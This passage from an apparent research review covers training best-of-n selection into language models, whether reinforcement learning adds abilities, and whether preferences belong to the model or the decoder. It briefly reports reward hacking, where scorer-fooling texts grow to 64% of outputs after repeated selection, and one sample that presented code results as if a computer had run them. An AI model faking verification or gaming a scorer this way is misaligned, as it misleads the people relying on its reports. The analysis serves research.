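The simplest way to train best-of-n into a model is to run best-of-n on many prompts and train the model on the selected answers. With unlimited data, this would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, but with realistic amounts, Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the original model. The method also discards every answer that isn't selected.

Their alternative, BoNBoN, uses the loser too. It draws eight answers to each prompt, keeps the best and the worst, and minimizes

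−a × ln p(best) + (1 − a) × (gap − target)²

where a sets the balance between the two terms. The gap is how much training has raised ln(p(best) / p(worst)) above its value in the original model. The target is the average gap that exact best-of-n would produce, which follows from the rank formula:

target = (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 the target is 18.1 nats, so the odds of the best answer against the worst should rise by a factor of about 76 million. Nearly all of this increase comes from making the worst answer less probable, since the best of eight answers typically becomes only about three times as probable.

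Neither term works well alone. A model trained only on the gap can reach the target by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the worst one falls further. This shifts probability to other answers, which tended to be very long in Gui and colleagues' experiments. The first term prevents this by keeping the best answer probable.

BoNBoN was tested on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. In dialogue, the model it trained beat the original about 85% of the time, close to the 89% that exact best-of-8 would achieve. To win as often, methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, changed the model more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of its answers. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length.

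Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train on texts from the model being trained instead of on best-of-n's winners. If repeated texts are rare, their objective is to maximize

(n − 1) × (average of ln u) − (KL divergence from the original model)

where u is again a text's rank among the original model's samples. This is the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback with ln u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). A larger n therefore costs nothing extra, because n is only a number in the formula. The program does have to estimate u, which it does by comparing each text's score with those of about 200 plain samples.

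Amini and colleagues first trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using several methods, and compared the resulting models on win rate and KL divergence. Of the models with the best trade-offs between the two, 50% came from their own method, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from BoNBoN and ordinary reinforcement learning. BoNBoN's poor result is hard to reconcile with Gui and colleagues' findings. Each team found its own method best in its own set-up, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

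Real best-of-n still did better than any of the models trained to imitate it. In one example from a summarization test, a separate reward model gave the original model's summary 3.1, the summary from ordinary reinforcement learning 4.6, the one from variational best-of-n 6.8 and the one from real best-of-n 9.2.

### How rounds of selection multiply

Suppose the scores stay fixed and training reproduces best-of-4 perfectly. A text from the original model ranks below quantile u of that model's scores with probability u. After one round the probability is u^4, because all four draws had to rank below u. The second round draws four texts from the new model, and all four rank below u with probability (u^4)^4, or u^16. Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model, and five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1024.

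The next table follows the earlier example in which one text in a thousand is worthless but fools the scorer into ranking it at the very top:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n, and ratio bound | KL from the original (nats) | Share of fooling texts | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 6% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 23% | 0.77 |
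| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 64% | 0.36 |

Each round makes an equally mild change to the previous model. No text becomes more than four times as probable, and the divergence is at most 0.64 nats. But after five rounds the ratio bound relative to the original model reaches 1,024, so a hidden harm that was tolerable at the start could be about a thousand times as large. A developer who tested each model only against its predecessor would miss this cumulative change.

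The compounding is also why the method is attractive. Five rounds need 20 draws for each training prompt, and afterwards every answer takes one draw instead of 1,024. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, use it to avoid drawing large batches. Their practical version repeats best-of-2, comparing the model with an "anchor", a copy that follows it slowly. For each prompt, the program draws one text from the model and two from the anchor, then:

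1. It raises the probability of the better anchor text.
2. It penalizes the model's own text by ln 16 if that text scores below both anchor texts.
3. It moves the anchor's weights a small step, such as 2% of the way, towards the model's.

The penalty of ln 16 approximates the −ln u in the variational method. A text of median rank, for which u is one half, scores below both anchor texts a quarter of the time. Its average penalty is therefore ln(16)/4, or ln 2, which is also the value of −ln u.

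Steps 1 and 2 both reduce the KL divergence between the model and best-of-n, but each reduces it as measured in a different direction. Imitating winners alone can spread the model's probability too widely, while penalizing losers alone can concentrate it on too few texts. In a summarization test, combining the two steps brought the model close to best-of-n in both directions.

In the same test, models that imitated a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped improving, while the repeated version's reward kept rising. With Google's Gemma 7B, the method also reached a higher reward at a given divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at four different strengths.

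Sessa and colleagues see not having to choose n in advance as an advantage, but nothing in the loop stops it at the right n. They suspect that relying on ranks makes the method more robust to reward hacking, which may be true when a few scores are far too high. It wouldn't help in the table above, where the ranks are wrong. Collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model between rounds could help, because texts that the first model scored too high might score lower under the second, though the values of n from each round would then no longer simply multiply.

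### The model as its own scorer

A model can also train on its own most probable answers, with no outside scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Sharpening can't add information that the model lacks, but it can still help because training does the hard search for probable texts once and stores the result in the weights.

One of their methods trains the model on the winners of best-of-n, with the text's log-probability as the score. In the Saturday example, perfect training with n = 2 would raise "Stay home" from 45% to 70% and leave 23% for the train and 7% for the bus. Greedy decoding would then output "Stay home" instead of "Take the train". Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable text if that text's probability exceeds one half. Each token in the text must then also have a probability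 above one half, so greedy decoding picks it at every step.

The number of samples needed depends on coverage, measured here by the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable text. On Saturday, this average is only 2.2. If the most probable text had a probability of one in a trillion, a method that learns only from the model's samples would need roughly a trillion of them. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid needing so many samples, under further assumptions about the model.

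Sharpening also relies on probable answers being good ones. For the headline about Thailand, drawing 10,000 translations and training on the most probable one would almost always teach the model to output nothing. Probable answers are more often good on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks, and choosing the most probable answer often beat greedy decoding. Training on such answers also improved accuracy in the cases they tried.

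Tomihari and Sato trained a model towards the power distribution. They ran power sampling with α = 4 on 500 competition problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the results. The table gives its accuracy on the separate MATH500 test:

| Model | Plain sampling | T = 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| After training on power samples | 64.3% | 72.2% | – |

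Plain samples from the trained model kept about two-thirds of power sampling's gain. Lowering the temperature recovered the rest, with the same compute as ordinary decoding. As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a network with random weights. This produced more probable texts, but accuracy stayed at zero.

They also prove that the trained model's accuracy falls short of its teacher's by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the teacher's divergence from the trained model. This bound guarantees some of the 20.6-point gain only if the divergence is very small, below 0.085 nats over a whole solution, or less than 0.0002 nats per token for a solution of 500 tokens. The measured accuracy is better evidence than the bound that the gain transfers.

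### New abilities or sharper ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with an outside checker does more than sharpen the model's existing probabilities. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If training had added abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original at every k.

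The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts per problem (k) reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Six training algorithms gave similar results. However, models trained on a stronger model's solutions solved problems that their originals could not.

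With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They looked at 25 grade-school math problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. It produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so guessing doesn't explain most of those successes.

Later work explains part of the pattern. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to how GRPO scores each answer:

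advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight, this happens 99.2% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts. Training therefore mostly reinforces solutions to problems the model can already solve fairly often.

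Their remedy first draws 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. A teacher then supplies worked solutions to 20 of those problems, the model trains on them, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

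This result extends what a model can solve, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a teacher can add abilities. Tomihari and Sato cite work that challenges them more directly, in which a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning beat the original model even at large k. Whether training only sharpens may therefore depend on how long it runs and how much it explores. Yue and colleagues contrast their results with reinforcement learning in games such as Go, where programs discovered new strategies.

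The dispute is also partly about what counts as new. The softmax gives every text some probability, so no correct proof is strictly absent from the original model, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce one. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one half. That 500,000-fold increase is sharpening relative to the original distribution, but it is a new ability for anyone limited to a hundred attempts. Pass@256 detects such a change but can't distinguish a solution that was absent before from one that was only very rare.

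### Search inside written reasoning

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason at length in writing before they answer. For a Saturday trip, a model might suggest the bus, write that the last one back leaves at five, reject it and choose the train. The decoder only draws one token at a time, but the resulting text contains proposals, a check and a choice.

A simple calculation shows how much this can achieve. Suppose 30% of a model's proposals are right, and its written check accepts 90% of right proposals and 20% of wrong ones. If the model keeps proposing until one passes, its final answer is right 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, of the time, after an average of 2.4 proposals. The proposals and checks all occur within one sampled output, which is then as accurate as repeated sampling with an equally imperfect scorer. If the check accepted everything, accuracy would fall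 to 30%.

Training can encourage this style in two ways. One is to train the model on examples of written search, which Cai and colleagues produced by instructing a teacher model to explore several paths, reflect on its own work and check for coherence. The other is reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer and so favours whatever reasoning tends to precede right answers. The style can already be present before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per question from an original model and found long, reflective, correct solutions to very hard competition problems.

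Some problems may require a model to write out its search. Huang and colleagues distinguish the parallel work of best-of-n, which training can compress into a single draw, from serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. They cite theoretical work showing that training can't compress serial reasoning in general. A network might therefore learn to give the winning travel suggestion at once but still need to write out a long calculation.

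Best-of-n's ratio bound doesn't apply to written search. The bound relies on n independent draws from one distribution, but each proposal in a line of reasoning depends on the earlier ones. After rejecting nine ordinary plans, a model might write a tenth that it would almost never have proposed first.

The written check can also be fake. In one of Tomihari and Sato's examples, a power sample reached the right answer in a text that included Python code and presented its result as if a computer had run it, although none had. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce that text as much as one with a genuine calculation.

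### What remains without the scorer

In ordinary best-of-n, replacing the scorer changes the next answer. After perfect training on best-of-n's choices, the model's plain samples already reflect the scorer's ranking, so the developer could delete the scorer without changing the answers. A new scorer would make no difference until someone used it to select answers or to train the model again.

The benefit of this training can also appear on prompts that the scorer never rated. Amini and colleagues trained their summarizers only on Reddit posts about relationships. The trained models mostly won about as often on posts about other subjects as on relationship posts. All the posts came from Reddit, so the test covers only a modest change of subject.

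Training selection into the weights removes the check on each answer. If the trained model writes something terrible in response to an unusual prompt, no scorer compares it with alternatives. The ratio bound also becomes approximate. Real best-of-8 can't make any text more than eight times as probable, but a network that imitates it imperfectly can, as the very long answers in Gui and colleagues' experiments suggest.

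In theory, neither training on good outputs nor best-of-n with a learned reward model is always better. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* compares them on the simplified task of generating strings of bits. If the networks can represent the correct solution, training learns faster than best-of-n as the strings get longer. Otherwise, the better method depends on how that assumption fails.

Training can also reduce variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyses the standard objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence. If a share p of people prefer one of two answers, and the original model gives both the same probability, the model that maximises this objective gives that answer a probability proportional to p^(1/β). With an 80–20 split and β = 0.1, a typical value, the majority's answer appears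 99.9999% of the time.

This is a problem when a user draws several samples. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which people prefer one technique 60% of the time, but only the other works. At β = 0.1, the trained model would try the working technique 1.7% of the time, so ten attempts would have only a 16% chance of including it. If the model matched people's preferences and tried it 40% of the time, that chance would be 99%.

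Raising the ordinary temperature restores some variety but damages the text. At T = 1.4, a DPO-trained model asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor sometimes produced strings of non-words. Slocum and colleagues instead change the training objective so that its optimum is a power distribution of the DPO model with an exponent below 1. This flattens the probabilities of whole texts, and it made the stories more varied with much less damage than raising the temperature did.

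Developers can also train a model for the decoder they intend to use, an approach called inference-aware alignment. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability s, and a reliable checker will choose among ten attempts. The chance of success is 1 − (1 − s)^10, so a small increase in s raises that chance by about 10 × (1 − s)^9 times as much. That multiplier is 9.1 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and 0.02 for one it solves half the time. Training for single answers would weight the two increases equally, while training for best-of-10 would give the first about 470 times as much weight. Training with the same checker can therefore produce different models, depending on how much selection the developer expects to do afterwards.

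## Whether the preference belongs to the model, the decoder or both

Training can move a scorer's ranking from the decoder into the network's weights, which makes it harder to say whose preference an answer shows. There are four main positions:

- **Decoder view:** the network only makes predictions, and selection begins with the decoder.
- **Model view:** the weights contain an ordering of outcomes, and the decoder sets how strictly the output follows it.
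- **Joint view:** only the running system has preferences.
- **Sceptical view:** nothing in the system has a preference until its behaviour is coherent across situations.

### The decoder view

The case for the decoder view has three premises:

1. A language model's probabilities are predictions of text.
2. A prediction doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance doesn't necessarily want rain.
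3. Nothing selects a text until a decoder draws one, searches for one or ranks several.

If all three are true, any preference ordering that explains the selection comes from the decoder. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case that fits well. A predictor forecasts what cameras will show, and a planning program always picks the action whose forecast shows the most happy people. The program might pick an action that only makes people look happy on camera. The aim of showing happy people comes entirely from the planning program, and an engineer could attach the same predictor to a program with the opposite aim.

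The essay *Simulators* defends the first premise for networks trained only to predict. This training never runs the network on its own output, so it doesn't reward the network for the consequences of what it writes. The same network can continue a villain's speech or the speech of the hero who defeats him. Janus, the essay's author, attributes the preferences to the characters in the text rather than to the decoder, much as we say that a student failed an exam and not that the laws of physics did.

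The pseudonymous writer porby reaches a similar position in an *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism". A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. If a user prompts a predictor to play strong chess, the simulated player has something like preferences about the board, but the predictor would continue a beginner's game just as readily. In a discussion of the *FAQ*, porby adds that whether the system has goals depends on what we count as the agent. A character or agent built from a goal-agnostic predictor will almost certainly have goals, even though the predictor inside it has none.

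These writers support the premises about prediction but don't endorse the decoder view's conclusion. The main objection is that the first premise stops being true after further training. Suppose a developer trains the Saturday model to imitate best-of-4 with the scorer that ranks the bus first. Plain sampling then outputs "Take the bus" 72% of the time, up from 27%. The decoder is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

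### The model view

The model view also rests on three premises:

1. One ordering predicts a model's choices between outcomes, including pairs that nobody used to construct it.
2. Changing the decoder changes how reliably the choices follow the ordering, but not the ordering itself.
3. The network's internal activations contain the ordering, so researchers can find it without looking at sampled text.

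Mazeika and colleagues offer evidence for all three. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer, "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, and the model answered each prompt ten times at T = 1. The researchers then gave every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and fitted the curves to the choices:

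P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means into a probability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to the network's activations, also predicted the utilities, more accurately in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

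For the second premise, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the measurement at several temperatures with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the mean utilities correlated above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because temperature can't reverse a choice between two single tokens. For example, if "A" has a probability of 60% at T = 1, it has 69% at T = 0.5 and 55% at T = 2.

When choices are averaged over the two orders of presentation, the favourite in each pair is the same at any temperature above zero, apart from sampling noise. Let a and b be the log odds of picking x in each order at temperature 1. On average, the model picks x more than half the time exactly when a + b is positive. A temperature of T divides both numbers by T, which doesn't change the sign of their sum.

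When a model writes its reasons first, greedy decoding is no longer guaranteed to give the model's most probable answer. Suppose the model begins by discussing cost 55% of the time and enjoyment 45% of the time. After discussing cost it answers "A" 60% of the time, and after discussing enjoyment it answers "B" 90% of the time. Plain sampling gives "B" 62.5% of the time, but greedy decoding always discusses cost and answers "A".

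A model may express different values in long answers than in short ones. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred models' values from their short answers to moral questions and from the order of the arguments in their long answers. The two sets of values were only very weakly correlated for pretrained models without further alignment training.

A different objection is that one set of weights can contain many preference orderings. Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various politicians. The utilities from its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those from its answers as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A defender of the model view can reply that training makes the helpful assistant the default character, but this narrows the claim to the ordering that the weights produce when the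 prompt doesn't call for another character.

### The joint view

According to the joint view, having a preference involves being disposed to act. A network alone only produces a table of probabilities, and the loop that draws tokens from it contains no information about buses or trains. Selecting an answer takes both, so only the running system can have a preference.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) treat questions about representing the world as mainly about the network, and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot, which developers build by sampling from the network. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents, which are larger programs built around a language model, can have both.

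What counts as one running system is less obvious. A company may process a single conversation in several data centres, and one chip may serve many conversations at once. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) therefore favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, over any piece of hardware. They also take seriously two views that identify the mind partly by its persona.

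The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also draws on internal vectors it computed at every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, one for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers at each of the 100 earlier tokens.

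Where the boundary is drawn may also affect how a model behaves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Douglas and colleagues that changing what a model treats as itself, such as its weights, its persona or the whole software system, can change its behaviour as much as changing its goals.

The joint view is true of almost any output and doesn't identify which part to change when the output is bad. Sometimes the contributions can be separated, as with the base model and the scorer under the tilted distribution. Temperature only rescales the gap between two tokens' scores, so no share of the result is due to temperature alone, but the network alone determines which token scores higher.

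### The sceptical view

Sceptics can accept that a model's answers fit an ordering in one experiment but deny that this is enough to show a preference, because a preference should also explain behaviour in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman found that the models they tested had coherent orderings but wrote no better when a high-ranked outcome was at stake. They did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they leave open that goal-like behaviour could appear in other settings or in future models.

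Goldstein and Levinstein are also undecided. They think the evidence that language models represent the world is quite strong, but the evidence that they have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. How models play games suggests planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but it doesn't settle the question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a different kind of scepticism in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a reply of "A" doesn't state a preference for A. An ordering could still predict when the system outputs "A", so their argument counts against reading a model's replies as statements of preference more than against attributing a preference in the sense used here.

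Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play also leads to scepticism if the characters don't last long enough to have preferences. Beckmann and Butlin think this understates how stable the characters have become. They point to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave like a malicious character on unrelated subjects. This behaviour is undesirable, but its coherence across situations is the kind of evidence sceptics ask for.

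### Choices with consequences

In most studies, models state their preferences, but nothing depends on the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models avoided longer versions of a task more when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They almost always preferred questions designed to elicit what they write when given free time over questions from real people. Between their most and least preferred types of question, the models typically had a 97% chance of choosing the most preferred.

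All 20 models ran at T = 1, so temperature can't explain the differences between them. But the study included no base models, so it can't separate the effects of learning to predict text from those of later training. Its findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a system could reliably choose one task over another without working harder for outcomes it ranks highly.

More capable models formed fewer cycles. Part of this trend may come from weaker models that tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, and it weakened to −0.60 without the models most biased by position. For workplace tasks, the correlation without those models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

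### Order, format and temperature

Researchers disagree about how to interpret position bias. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to pick "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues think the models were expressing indifference when forced to choose. In support, they found that averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when they varied the language, punctuation, wording and option labels.

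Other studies found more sensitivity. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how their agreement with the opinions changed. Changing the option labels or the order of the options mattered more than rewording the question. Reversing the order usually reversed the direction of the measured change, so using only one order could have led to the opposite conclusion about the training's effect.

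*PriceBench* (2026), which tests how models choose between travel bookings, found five models that nearly always took the first option under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.7, four of them still took it at least 89% of the time. The fifth, a very small model, took it only 52% of the time, but its choices then had almost nothing to do with the options' price or quality. Sampling can therefore weaken a model's bias toward the first option without revealing an underlying preference.

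Among models that responded to the options, changing the format or asking for reasoning changed the strength of their preferences but not the direction. Utilities fitted to choices between two options also predicted the pick from five options 42–52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is fairly good evidence that the preference ordering carries over, at least to a closely related task.

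Low temperatures make a ranking look more stable. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested ten temperatures and found that the overlap in the top five options, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 at T = 0.2 and 0.81 at T = 1. The main findings also held under greedy decoding. But a stable ranking doesn't necessarily reflect a strong preference, because low temperatures exaggerate small gaps in probability.

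*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers to a risk questionnaire with their choices in dilemmas, using three prompts and three levels of reasoning. The results suggest that models that reason more might have more coherent attitudes to risk.

### A model that sets its own temperature

Some systems have no clear boundary between model and decoder. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, trained a small module to choose the temperature for Llama 3 8B, an open chatbot model:

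1. The module reads the same internal state from which the network computes its next-token scores. It gives a probability to each temperature on a fixed list.
2. For each prompt, the system writes several replies, drawing temperatures from the module's probabilities.
3. A reward model, or a check of the final answer, identifies the best and worst replies.
4. Training makes the temperatures behind the best reply more probable relative to those behind the worst. Llama's own weights stay frozen.

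After training, the module picks the temperature to which it assigns the highest probability, either once per reply or separately for every token. It learned to use low temperatures for mathematics, intermediate ones for general requests and higher ones for creative writing. Across tasks, this worked better than any single fixed temperature.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the module in two ways. In one description, it passes a temperature to an external mechanism that draws the word. In the other, it is part of the model, whose next-token probabilities are an average over temperatures:

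p(token) = sum of P(T) × p_T(token) over all temperatures T on the list

If the module gave T = 1 and T = 0.5 equal probability on Saturday, the system would start with "Take" 57% of the time. The two descriptions are equivalent when the system draws the temperature at random, so the output can't show whether the module belongs to the model or the decoder.

### The swap test and the source test

Two tests can be applied to each kind of system. The swap test changes the decoder while the weights stay fixed, then changes the weights while the decoder stays fixed. The source test asks what determined which outcome ranks above which, as opposed to how strongly the system favours it. The table shows the swap test for the Saturday answers, with "bus" and "home" standing for the full texts:

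| System | New decoder, same weights | New weights, same decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Exact search changes the answer from the train to home | Exchanging the probabilities of "Take" and "Stay" changes it from the train to home |
| Best-of-4, bus-first scorer | A home-first scorer raises home from 4% to 91% | If the model gives the bus only 0.1%, the output is the bus 0.4% of the time |
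| Model distilled from that best-of-4 | Plain sampling, greedy decoding and exact search all favour the bus | With the original weights, plain sampling gives the bus 27% instead of 72% |
| Adaptive Decoding | New temperatures can change which whole text is most likely | New scores can change which token is most likely |

Under greedy decoding, the network ranks the possible first words and the decoder commits to the top one. The decoder's rule contains no information about trains, but it determines whether the answer depends on the ranking of first words or of whole texts. The choice of "Take the train" over "Stay home" therefore belongs to the network and the decoder together.

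When an outside scorer ranks the options, the ordering comes from the scorer, which is part of the decoder. The view that the preference belongs to the decoder therefore fits this case best, though the model's probabilities still limit the choice.

After distillation, the two tests seem to disagree. The swap test points to the weights, because the bus stays ahead under several decoders and the scorer is no longer needed. The source test traces the ordering to the scorer. That origin counts against the model view only if a preference has to originate inside its owner, a requirement that would also exclude the many preferences people get from their parents and surroundings.

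In Adaptive Decoding, the frozen network ranks the tokens, and the module sets how strictly the system follows that ranking. The reward model's ordering of whole replies can influence the output only to a limited extent, through the choice of temperatures. Suppose the reward model ranked the bus first. A module that sets a temperature for every token could use one near zero for the first word, to get "Take", and a very high one for the last, which would raise the bus from 27% to nearly 50%. No temperature would make the bus more likely than the train, because the network scores "train" slightly higher than "bus".

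### Is there a neutral decoder?

Any attempt to separate the model's ordering from the decoder's is open to the objection that sampling at T = 1 is itself a chosen decoder, so there may be no neutral way to read the model.

Plain sampling at T = 1 is a choice, but it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a researcher with access to the network can compute the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, without drawing a token. For a model trained only to predict text, T = 1 is also justified because training penalizes probabilities that are too sharp or too flat at that temperature. The model's forecast for "Take" is therefore 55%, which the decoder raises to 60% at T = 0.5.

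This justification is weaker after reward-based training, because the developer's settings partly determine how sharp the probabilities are. Even the line between weights and temperature is partly a convention, since the same sharpening can be stored in either. If a developer doubled every score in the network's last layer, decoding at T = 2 would give the same outputs as the original model at T = 1, and decoding at T = 1 would give the same outputs as the original at T = 0.5.

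Such rescaling never changes the order of two tokens at the same step, but it can change the order of two whole texts. On Saturday, "Take the train" is more likely than "Take the bus" at every temperature and under the power distribution, so this slight preference belongs to the model's weights. Only an outside scorer, or a utility that gives the bus extra credit, can reverse it. At low temperatures, "Take the train" also becomes more likely than "Stay home", so a claim that the system prefers staying home is incomplete unless it specifies the decoder.
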